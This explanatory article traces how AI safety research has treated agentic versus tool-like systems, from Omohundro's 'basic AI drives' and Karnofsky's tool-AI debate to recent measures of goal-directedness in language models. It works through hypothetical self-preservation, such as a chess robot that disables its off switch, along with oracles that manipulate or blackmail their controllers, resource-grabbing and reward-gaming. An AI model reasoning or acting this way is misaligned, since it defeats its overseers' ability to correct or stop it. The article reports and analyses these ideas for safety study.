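# Agents and Non-Agents in AI Safety Research: How the Field's Focus Has Shifted

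## What makes an AI system agentic or non-agentic?

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers never intended. Since the 2000s, researchers have disagreed, and have several times changed their minds, about which kind of system to study. Much of the disagreement concerns agents. An agent, or agentic system, chooses actions over time to bring about some outcome. One example is a program that books a customer's travel and rebooks it if a flight is cancelled. A non-agentic system, such as a weather model, is meant to predict, answer or advise without pursuing outcomes of its own. The distinction matters because many arguments about danger from AI are about goals. For instance, instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival, and this claim doesn't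 obviously apply to a weather model.

Non-agentic designs go by several names. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the term "tool AI" for a system that works out and displays options but leaves people to act, roughly as a route planner does. A predictor is a model trained to estimate how likely events, statements or next words are. These categories overlap, since a predictor serves as an oracle when people ask it questions, and most tools contain a predictor.

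### How training methods differ

Most current AI systems are built with machine learning. Engineers adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs score well on a measure called the training objective, rather than writing rules for the system's behaviour. What the objective rewards varies a good deal between training methods.

In supervised learning, engineers train a model on examples labeled with the right answers, such as ten thousand chest scans, each with a radiologist's diagnosis. The model produces a diagnosis for each scan, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to bring that diagnosis closer to the radiologist's. The score measures agreement with the labels and does not take into account whether any patient recovers.

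Self-supervised learning doesn't need a labeller. The training procedure hides part of the data, usually the next word for a language model, and scores the model on how well it predicts that part. The standard penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, so the penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. This rewards accurate probabilities, regardless of how the text might affect a reader. A language model that has had only this training is called a base model.

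Reinforcement learning (RL) works by trial and error. The model acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward, sometimes much later. Training makes behaviour that earned reward more likely. RL rewards the total consequences of a sequence of actions, so it can favour an action with an immediate disadvantage if that action leads to reward later. The model's actions also help determine what data it receives next, whereas a model trained on a fixed archive receives the same next example whatever it outputs. Companies use a variant called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's comparisons of outputs, to turn base models into assistants.

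### One hospital, four systems

Suppose a hospital uses around 400 vials of an antibiotic a month. Its pharmacy trains a forecaster on five years of records. The forecaster predicts that the hospital will use 430 vials next month, with a 90% chance that the true figure falls between 380 and 480. A pharmacist reads this and decides how many to buy. The forecaster works well if its probabilities are accurate.

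A recommender also suggests how many vials to order. The forecast alone cannot determine this, because someone has to specify how bad a shortage is compared with waste. If the hospital judges a missing vial to be nine times as bad as an expired one, the best order on average is the amount that will suffice with probability 9/(9+1), or 90%. For this forecast, that is about 470 vials if the errors follow a bell curve. The system now uses a ranking of outcomes, but the hospital supplied it, and the pharmacist can ignore the advice.

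The ordering program does the same calculation but sends the order for 470 straight to the supplier, without a person in between. If an error in the records inflates the forecast tenfold, the supplier delivers the inflated order.

The cost-cutter has a looser task, which is to keep the drug's total cost down over the coming year. Each week it places an order and receives the bills and stock counts, which RL uses to adjust its ordering. Each order affects the next week's options, and nobody has specified how to save money. The system may learn to use bulk discounts. It may also learn to keep stock low, because ward doctors then switch patients to a different drug, which reduces recorded demand and the bill. If the reward counts only this drug's cost, training will reinforce keeping stock low as readily as using discounts. The forecaster learned from an archive, so it could never have improved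 its score by causing a shortage.

### Three places where agency can lie

Agency can lie in the training objective, in the trained model, or in the deployed system, which is the model plus its scaffold (the ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to tools). Any of these can be agentic when the others are not, so looking only at the finished product is not enough to classify a system.

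Base models are the clearest case. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a goal-free predictor named Scientist AI. They argue that a language model trained to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, and that instruction tuning and RLHF typically make it goal-directed. They add that even the untuned model can drive an agent. A scaffold writes a goal into the input at every step, the model returns roughly what a person with that goal would have written, and the scaffold carries it out. The combined system then pursues a goal, although neither the model nor its training objective favours any outcome. Similarly, if the hospital used a loop to test a hundred order schedules against its forecast each week and send off the cheapest, the result would come fairly close to the cost-cutter.

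The reverse mismatch is also possible. The hospital might train the cost-cutting system by RL in a simulation, then let it only print suggestions. Because training rewarded outcomes, the model may well have kept the habits this produced, such as keeping stock low, but the deployed system is a tool. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully the pharmacist reviews the suggestions. If she approves them all unread, the system is effectively an agent again.

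### Agency as a matter of degree

For reasons like these, some researchers have given up on a yes-or-no definition. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal that its operators or designers set without their spelling out how;
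- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human mediating or stepping in;
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

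They illustrate this with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest, including choosing which papers count. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots are autonomous but not agents, because they run without an operator but only do a fixed job. The hospital's ordering program is much like such a robot. It scores higher than the recommender only on directness, while the cost-cutter scores much higher than both on underspecification and planning.

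Bengio and colleagues name three pillars of agency. Affordances are the range of actions open to a system. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Goal-directedness, in their sense, means favouring one outcome in the environment over another, all else being equal. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers of an AI that escapes human control, so designers could prevent most of those dangers by removing any one of them.

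Bengio and colleagues' test for goal-directedness is strict enough that changing how a classifier's errors are weighted can give it a preference. Suppose a hospital has a drug shortage one week in ten, and a classifier estimates the probability of a shortage next week. With no further evidence, its best answer under the ordinary logarithmic penalty is 10%. If the engineers count errors on shortage weeks double, the best answer becomes 0.2/(0.2+0.9), or about 18%. Bengio and colleagues hold that the ordinary classifier has no goal, but that the reweighted one has a preference because someone arbitrarily chose to favour one class.

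The two accounts classify a plain forecaster differently. Under Chan and colleagues' account, it has some goal-directedness because it acts as if trained for a quantifiable objective, accuracy. Under Bengio and colleagues' account, it has none because being accurate does not involve preferring one state of the world over another. This stricter account is more useful for judging non-agentic designs, since Chan and colleagues' wording would count almost every trained model as slightly agentic.

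Some writers reject the term "agent" for machines altogether. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, takes a humanist view in which agency requires forethought, intentionality and the capacity to reflect on oneself, and concludes that current AI systems are tools. She is partly concerned that describing machines as agents gives away something that belongs to people. Chan and colleagues share the concern about responsibility and insist that it stays with humans, but they use "agency" in a narrower sense that does not involve consciousness. The two senses conflict less than they appear to, because a system told to cut hospital costs could leave a ward short of antibiotics even if it cannot reflect on itself.

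### A test for agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose identifying agents by experiment instead of with a checklist. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if a change in the effects of its actions would lead it to change its policy (its rule for choosing actions). A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same if the pipe were widened, so it is not an agent.

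Their worked example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is to the right with probability q = 0.9 and to the left otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenters set q to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that is after cheese starts going left once it has had enough trials to learn of the change.

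The mouse's decision D affects its position X, which affects its utility U, so the causal graph is D → X → U. Each variable also has a mechanism, written with a tilde, that determines how it depends on the variables before it. X̃ contains p, Ũ contains q, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. Changing p or q changes the decision rule, so the graph also has the arrows X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃. These arrows run opposite to the order of events because the rule depends on what happens after the decision.

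Kenton and colleagues then distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is "terminal" if Ṽ still responds to W̃ when the experimenters cut W off from its own effects, but stops responding when they cut V off from its effects. Ũ → D̃ is terminal, but X̃ → D̃ is not, because the mouse would have no reason to adjust to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. Their algorithm marks a variable with an incoming terminal arrow as a decision and a variable with an outgoing one as a utility. The algorithm recovers the correct graph under the paper's assumptions, which include that agents respond optimally to every change.

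Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. If a heater began to cool the room, the thermostat on the wall would carry on as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent, though the thermostat together with its designers is. Similarly, in RL, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces. A cost-cutting system that keeps learning would therefore be an agent, while a frozen copy would not, even though the copy goes on cutting costs for as long as conditions hold. Frozen language models are harder to classify because a user can describe changed circumstances in the prompt, and the model's choices may change without any retraining.

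### A measure of goal-directedness

The test above gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a number, and they base it on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. One first picks the decisions to examine and a utility function that the system might be optimising. For every level of average utility that is attainable, one finds the most random policy that attains it. These policies stand for optimisers of every degree of competence, with no other assumptions built in. One then takes whichever of them best predicts the observed behaviour and subtracts the score of blind guessing:

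MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, π is the system's actual policy, m ranges over the model policies just described, d is a decision, s is the information the system has when making that decision, and n is the number of options. The sum is over all decisions, and E is the average over behaviour under π.

One example is a mouse that can tell where the cheese is and heads for it 80% of the time. The best model policy also gives that move a probability of 80%, and its average log score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing between two directions scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, while a mouse that never errs gets the maximum of 0.69. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any system with respect to something it cannot affect. A mouse that always flees the cheese also scores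 0.69, because it is just as predictable as one that always heads for it. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell as they made a policy more random. It also fell for optimal policies when they made the goal easier to reach, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying.

The paper acknowledges that computing the score requires running different policies in the environment, which may not be feasible in large settings. The score also depends on which outcomes the investigator measures, so a low score may only mean that they picked the wrong variable. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so the paper sees little point in scoring a language model against the text it produces.

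### Goal-directedness in language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures of this sort mix up willingness with ability. A weak model that tries hard and a strong one that slacks can end with the same result. Their own definition is

GD = (A − B) / (C − B)

where A is the model's average return on a task, B is what random choices would earn, and C is what the model would earn if it made full use of the abilities it has. A score of 1 means full use, even when the task goes badly.

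The researchers estimated C by splitting tasks into parts. In each task, a model works with three to five blocks on a simulated table. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and the model can measure them any number of times, with a random error whose standard deviation is a tenth of the height. One task is to build the tallest possible two-block tower. Others are to build two towers as close to equal in height as possible, and in some versions one action in five goes wrong and snippets of Wikipedia interrupt the task. The researchers tested each skill separately, simulated how well a model with those skills could do on the whole task, and compared that with the model's actual performance. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025.

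Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the data are consistent with a full score for both. The shortfall was largest in gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. The models ranked in much the same order from task to task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

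All of this concerns only the goal given in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned to give short or quick answers could look like it is slacking. They also left out "thinking" models, which kept inventing the environment's replies, and every model they tested is now more than a year old. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current agents, though the method will stay useful for longer.

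In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grid mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were steps towards it. An observer who saw only the moves might think the model had a second goal. The researchers also decoded the model's internal activity and recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. They conclude that behaviour alone is not enough to establish what an agent is pursuing.

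Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that examining a system's internals would settle whether it is goal-directed. A mouse in a maze might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Its behaviour in one maze fits all three, and researchers probing its internal states would still have to decide what to look for. The calculations also become intractable when several agents respond to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, rather than an objective property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this when they warn about the choice of variables. The argument counts against using any single number for how agentic a system is, but much less against narrower experiments. For example, researchers could change the hospital's accounts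 so that shortages no longer save money, train the cost-cutter further, and check whether it still runs the stock down.

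## Why did early AI safety theory centre on agents, and who objected?

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. No such AI existed yet, so the institute's staff had to reason from theory, much of it taken from economics and statistics. As Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone recount in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), safety researchers in the 2000s moved from speculative futurism to decision theory, and AI research at large was also coming to model AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, used the same model to examine superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

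The institute's plans also centred on an agent. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to rewrite itself would become vastly more capable than people and could then have nearly absolute physical power over the world. He wanted that AI to be "Friendly", meaning that its actions would benefit humanity on the whole. On this view, the main problem was which goals to give an agent, and people paid much less attention to whether to build one at all.

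### The expected-utility agent

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of o given a, and U(o) is the utility of o. An expected-utility maximiser takes whichever available action has the highest EU.

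In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that such a system can be harmful even if its goals are harmless. He presented the paper in March 2008 at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In the talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off.

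Some invented numbers show why the robot might disable its off switch. Suppose its utility is the number of games it wins, and it expects to win five a day for 100 days, or 500 in all. There is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off after day 10, when it will have won only 50. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 50 = 410. If it can spend one day disabling the switch, it expects 99 × 5 = 495, so it disables the switch, even though it has no fear of death and nobody told it to survive. If disabling the switch took 20 days, the robot would expect at most 400 wins and would leave the switch alone.

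### Why should a capable system maximise anything?

Omohundro used a theorem from the foundations of economics to argue that advanced systems would have utility functions. John von Neumann began this line of work in the 1940s. As Omohundro stated the theorem, an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or others can exploit it, so that it loses resources and gains nothing by its own standards.

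He illustrates this with a traveller whose preferences are circular: she prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose she starts in New York and will pay $100 each time to move to a city she prefers. She pays to go to Memphis, then to Chicago, then back to New York, and ends up where she started with $300 less. Economists call this kind of trap a money pump.

Omohundro thought that markets and natural selection push people and animals towards consistency, but only where a competitor is currently exploiting an inconsistency. He expected an AI that could inspect and rewrite its own code to also look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, and to remove them if doing so took few enough resources. In the limit, it would behave like the rational agent of economics textbooks.

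### Instrumental convergence, step by step

Omohundro's drives follow from this model. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The system chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve its goal.
2. A change to its own software affects everything it does afterwards. More efficient algorithms therefore pay off over its whole future, and it has reason to improve itself.
3. A change to its goal would last just as long, and by the standard of its present goal the result would usually be bad. It therefore has reason to make its goal explicit and to guard it.
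4. A system that is switched off or destroyed plays no more chess, so it has reason to protect itself.
5. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more space, time, energy and matter. It therefore has reason to acquire them, and unless the goal itself counts harm to others, that harm does not weigh against doing so.

He expected that attempts to block these tendencies would fail. If programmers denied the system access to its own code, it might build a second system to do the forbidden computation, because it would treat the barrier as another obstacle to its goal. But he also defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it, and he listed exceptions to the third step. For example, a system might add to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and reveal this to its rivals to deter them.

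The exact wording of the goal also matters. If the chess robot's utility is the number stored in its win counter, the best plan is to increase the counter and stop playing. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining utility over what they want to happen in the world.

Bostrom generalised these drives under the name instrumental convergence. In his best-known example, a superintelligent system is told to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth into a paperclip factory and prevents people from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Setting a limit does not obviously help. A system that must make exactly one million paperclips can never be certain it has counted correctly, so it can always raise the probability of success a little by building more machinery to recount them.

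Another natural remedy is to give shutdown some utility of its own. According to Burden and colleagues, Nate Soares and others found that no value works. Suppose again that the chess robot expects 500 wins if left to play. If shutdown is worth 100, the robot gains by blocking the switch. If shutdown is worth 600, the robot gains by alarming its operators until they press the switch. If shutdown is worth exactly 500, the robot is indifferent between playing and being shut down, but it now has a reason to gamble. An even chance of 900 wins or none is normally worth 450, less than ordinary play. But if the robot can provoke a shutdown whenever the gamble fails, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 900 + 0.5 × 500 = 700.

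The argument needs one more premise, since a very intelligent system might come to have decent goals through its intelligence. Bostrom denied this with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Yudkowsky held the same view. When he later challenged the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) to say which part of the case he rejected, Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest of the thesis too full of jargon to judge.

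Burden and colleagues report an objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that I find harder to dismiss than Caplan's complaint.

Even if most possible goals lead to resource-grabbing, this does not show that the systems people build will have such goals, because developers choose from a small and unusual part of the possibilities. Similarly, most ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but engineers select hard for closed windows. Burden and colleagues consider the evidence on this selection by AI developers unclear. Developers could correct bad behaviour that they notice in weaker systems, but a system that quickly became good at deception might hide it from them. The argument about resource-grabbing also assumes a system that already selects actions to serve a goal, and the critics of 2012 disputed that assumption.

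### Oracles

Yudkowsky had argued in his essay *Dreams of Friendliness* that oracles would still need goals to decide how to think. An oracle has to choose what to learn, which information to keep, and which of countless possible answers to give, and he thought these choices required a powerful optimisation process.

Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle" for these systems, according to the *Oracle AI* wiki page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. In 2012 he, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published *Thinking inside the box*, a long study of how to build and control an oracle. They covered physical confinement ("boxing"), ways to measure an oracle's accuracy, and which questions are safe to ask. They also discussed utility indifference, which means adjusting a system's utility function so that it neither gains nor loses utility if some event, such as its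 own shutdown, happens.

The dangers they listed mostly come from the oracle's answers. Even a perfectly boxed oracle affects the world through what people do after reading its output. A sufficiently skilled one might get its controllers to release it through manipulation, feigned benevolence, bribery or blackmail. Its answers might also lead to its release less directly. The authors concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Armstrong later worked on "counterfactual" oracles, which are meant to remove the incentive to influence readers.

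These dangers arise only if the oracle prefers some outcomes to others. A system with no preference about its own release has no reason to bribe anyone, although its answers could still do harm by accident.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

Holden Karnofsky challenged this presupposition on 11 May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. GiveWell had been asked to evaluate the institute as a charity, and Karnofsky (2012) explained why he would not recommend it. His second objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents.

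His example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. One could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as one could to anything's, but the program does not act so as to maximise a number, and it has no reason to trick the user into taking a particular road. Karnofsky expressed the general contrast as two short sets of instructions:

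- **Tool:** (1) Work out which action A would maximise parameter P, given data set D. (2) Summarise the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions score well.
- **Agent:** (1) Work out which action A would maximise parameter P, given data set D. (2) Carry out A.

The first step is the same for tools and agents. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate that step from the second, they can choose which second step to write, and that they could do this with practically all existing software. He therefore thought tools should be the default picture of AGI. He added, less confidently, that intelligence itself seems to involve scoring possible actions before taking any of them.

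Karnofsky distinguished his tool AI from the oracles in the literature. He interpreted Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's oracle as an agent with a utility function, which people hoped to contain in a box. He made a similar complaint about Omohundro, whose paper defines an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. Under that definition, the paper's conclusion that AIs have drives does not cover tools.

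Karnofsky expected three replies. The first was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, which would inevitably produce an agent. He answered that people could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool. The second was that a tool would need to collect data, which is a kind of action. He answered that the tool would treat its data as fixed and could recommend collecting more. The third was that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do this would be unlikely to slow down for the institute's theory of Friendliness, so security measures would be a better response than more theory. This answers the institute, but in making the argument he concedes that agents might outcompete tools even if tools are safe.

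Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, reviewed a draft. He thought some of the criticism was wrong, but agreed that the institute had not addressed the point about tools in clear argumentative writing.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied later in 2012 with four points.

Yudkowsky argued that planning tools and agents require the same expertise, because a powerful version of either would need a predictive model of the world and some way to locate the user within it. He compared Karnofsky to someone who thinks an expert in optimising orange sales could not do the same for bananas. He conceded that a tool that never modified itself would remove one part of the work.

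**Tools have hidden problems too.** Karnofsky had described his tool as a program that predicts the outcome of every possible action and reports the best one. Yudkowsky objected that no real program could check every action. Search can be hard even when outcomes are easy to calculate. For the Rubik's Cube, 15 years passed between the proof that some positions need at least 20 moves and a program that could solve every position in 20. A tool that beat human planners at general problems would have to invent new search methods, and its answers would depend on those methods as well as on how it was told to score outcomes.

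The report to the user was no simpler. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that makes a cancer-curing protein, its users may be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted. Requiring that the user end up with accurate beliefs could also go wrong, as Yudkowsky illustrated with an example borrowed from a forum commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool accurately answers that he will certainly die soon. He then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

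**Yudkowsky argued that tools were not the obvious solution.** Prominent AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not proposed them, and other writers had each found a different solution obvious. He also disputed Karnofsky's picture of software. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, cars adjust their fuel mix without the driver's input, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people notice the programs that advise them because those are the ones they see, but in most other cases, asking a human takes too much time and effort or adds too little.

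**The field needs specialists.** Someone has to judge how much safer, if at all, routing plans through a human makes them, and Yudkowsky thought that learning to do this takes years of study.

The first two points are about whether anyone could build a tool that is both very capable and safe. The third point's remarks about cars and trading programs are about what developers will build, and they would hold even if safe tools were easy to make. The rest of that point and all of the fourth defend the institute's priorities and have little bearing on either question.

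The second point is the most damaging to Karnofsky's argument, but it depends on how the tool writes its summary. If the program selects the summary with the best effect on the reader, the reporting step is itself a maximisation, and the reader is part of what the program manipulates. Karnofsky had said that neither step was an instruction to maximise anything in the world. The dispute therefore depends on whether a program can explain a very complicated plan well without choosing its words by their effects.

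In the discussion that followed, Karnofsky argued that programmers routinely build interfaces that make complex software understandable. Yudkowsky answered that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and that its predictions would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good tools for explaining them. He also asked whether something like AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, could be run as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that there would be no plan in human terms to display, because AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, using a vast mixture of programs whose internal workings its users could not interpret.

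Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, developed the problem of summaries further. A tool asked to prevent human suffering might rank a plan to kill everyone above a plan to cure all diseases. That does no harm if people can read the list and pick the second plan. But the actual plans would be long sequences of purchases, emails and computer commands, and people would have to judge them from the tool's summaries. If the standard for a good summary is that people in the future will agree it was good, the top plan might be one that alters people so that they agree. Armstrong concluded that the standard for summaries takes over the role of the utility function and is about as hard to get right.

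Armstrong also noticed that if a tool ranked plans by whether they would work, the top plans would be those that people never want to stop, or cannot stop until too late. A visibly murderous plan would score badly because people would abandon it after the first few deaths. Plans that keep the AI involved would also tend to score well, since a superintelligent adviser is a useful resource. He judged a tool only slightly safer than an agent and preferred oracles. Several commenters objected that he had assumed a system far more powerful and opaque than the one Karnofsky had in mind. That objection seems right, and it limits the argument to tools whose plans people cannot check for themselves.

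### Bostrom's four types

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared these designs and added two more. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world for broad and perhaps very long-range purposes.

| Type | What it does | Can people confine it? | A main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Yes | It gives its operators great power and little protection from their own mistakes |
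| Genie | Carries out one command at a time | Partly | It has to grasp what the commander meant |
| Sovereign | Acts on an open-ended mandate | No | Its designers have to get it right the first time |
| Tool | Runs as programmed, with no goals of its own | Depends on the design | A powerful search may find solutions that nobody intended |

The middle column oversimplifies the ranking. An oracle is the easiest to confine, but whoever controls it could use its answers to dominate everyone else. Operators cannot hijack a sovereign once it is running, and its designers might build in some protection against foolish use, although it is the hardest of the three to correct. Bostrom also thought genies and sovereigns differ less than they seem to. A genie that followed its commands literally would be dangerous, and one that reliably understood the intention behind them could probably be trusted with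 a wider mandate.

He accepted that ordinary software makes a safe tool, since programmers work out the solution and the machine follows it. He was worried about software that searches for the solution itself. The search can satisfy the formal criterion in a way nobody wanted, and a powerful enough search might also begin to plan how to carry out its work, for example by acquiring more computing power. He described an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without using a capacitor. The resulting circuit worked by acting as a radio receiver and picking up signals from nearby computers. This is good evidence that a search can produce unwanted solutions, but much weaker evidence that it might begin to plan, since the algorithm had no plan to deceive anyone.

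Bostrom did not conclude that any one option was best. He also said little about dividing the work among many limited systems, an approach Eric Drexler later proposed and called AI services.

### Does coherence imply goals?

These warnings about agents all depend on the claim that a sufficiently capable system will behave as a utility maximiser. The usual argument for this claim is the coherence argument, a general form of the traveller's money pump. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), states it in terms of dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. Anyone who departs from expected-utility theory must be following a dominated strategy. A superintelligent system would presumably avoid such strategies, so it would look to us like an expected-utility maximiser.

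Shah accepted the mathematics but denied that it implies anything about goals. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history in which it makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history. The same construction works for any behaviour, so we can't predict whether a system will gather resources or resist shutdown just from knowing that it maximises some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues later ran into the same difficulty with their measure of goal-directedness.

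The money pump argument weakens in the same way. Writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Katja Grace imagined an airline boasting that it had money-pumped a passenger who paid $300 to fly from New York to Memphis, Chicago and home again. The passenger may simply have enjoyed the trip. Paying to end up where she started is irrational only if she cares about which city she is in and not about the journey.

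One reply is to let a system's utility depend only on the state of the world, not on the history that led there. This makes it harder to count the twitching robot as a maximiser, and it makes the circular traveller irrational again. Another reply is to look at what the system would do in other circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do with their mouse. Shah granted that expected-utility maximisation then has real content, but he maintained that coherence arguments do not imply danger from AI without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

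Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied differently, arguing that coherence arguments may imply pressure against a behaviour even though they don't rule it out. The twitching robot is logically possible, but the important question is where a system ends up if it starts with some inconsistent preferences and then removes the inconsistencies.

Suppose the hospital's cost-cutter will pay $40 to avoid a missing vial in one ward but only $10 in another, although a shortage is equally bad in both. It could prevent more shortages for the same money by shifting some spending from the first ward to the second, which would make it better at the job it was already doing. Starting to value the precise history of its past orders would make it just as coherent, but would be a strange way to resolve the conflict.

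On this view, coherence strengthens whatever goals are already there. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) agrees with Shah that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and does not logically require goal-directedness. Burden and colleagues similarly expect that some initial goal-directedness would create at least some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards stronger goal-directedness, but they do not think the outcome is guaranteed. They also note that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously choose their behaviour by maximising a utility function.

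Grace's argument therefore applies much more to the cost-cutter than to the forecaster. The cost-cutter already trades one outcome off against another, so it has preferences that could become more consistent. If the forecaster gives probabilities that contradict each other, correcting them makes it more accurate but doesn't give it a preference about how many vials the hospital uses. Developers could still give it one through further training or a scaffold, and the writer Gwern Branwen argued that they would have strong economic reasons to do so.

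## Did game-playing successes turn safety research toward reinforcement-learning agents?

The agents in the safety theory of the 2000s were hypothetical. From 2013, AI companies used RL to train programs to play games, and some of these programs beat the best human players. Within a few years, safety researchers were running their own experiments, many of them on RL agents. This timing suggests that the game-playing successes drew safety research toward such agents, but researchers may also have chosen them because safety theory was already about agents and because experiments in games take few resources to run.

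### Atari, Go, chess and Dota

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent on seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, the following year. The agent received the screen's pixels, the change in the score and a list of possible joystick moves, but nobody told it the rules or what the objects on the screen were.

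The agent's main component was a neural network, a model that passes its input through layers of adjustable calculations. For each possible move, the network estimated how much reward the agent would collect from then on if it played as well as possible. The correct estimates, written Q, satisfy this equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current situation, a is the move, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the moves a′ available there. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps later is worth about 0.37 of a point now. Training repeatedly nudges the network's estimate on the left towards the value on the right, a method known as Q-learning. The agent chooses the move with the highest estimate, apart from some random moves that let it discover new possibilities.

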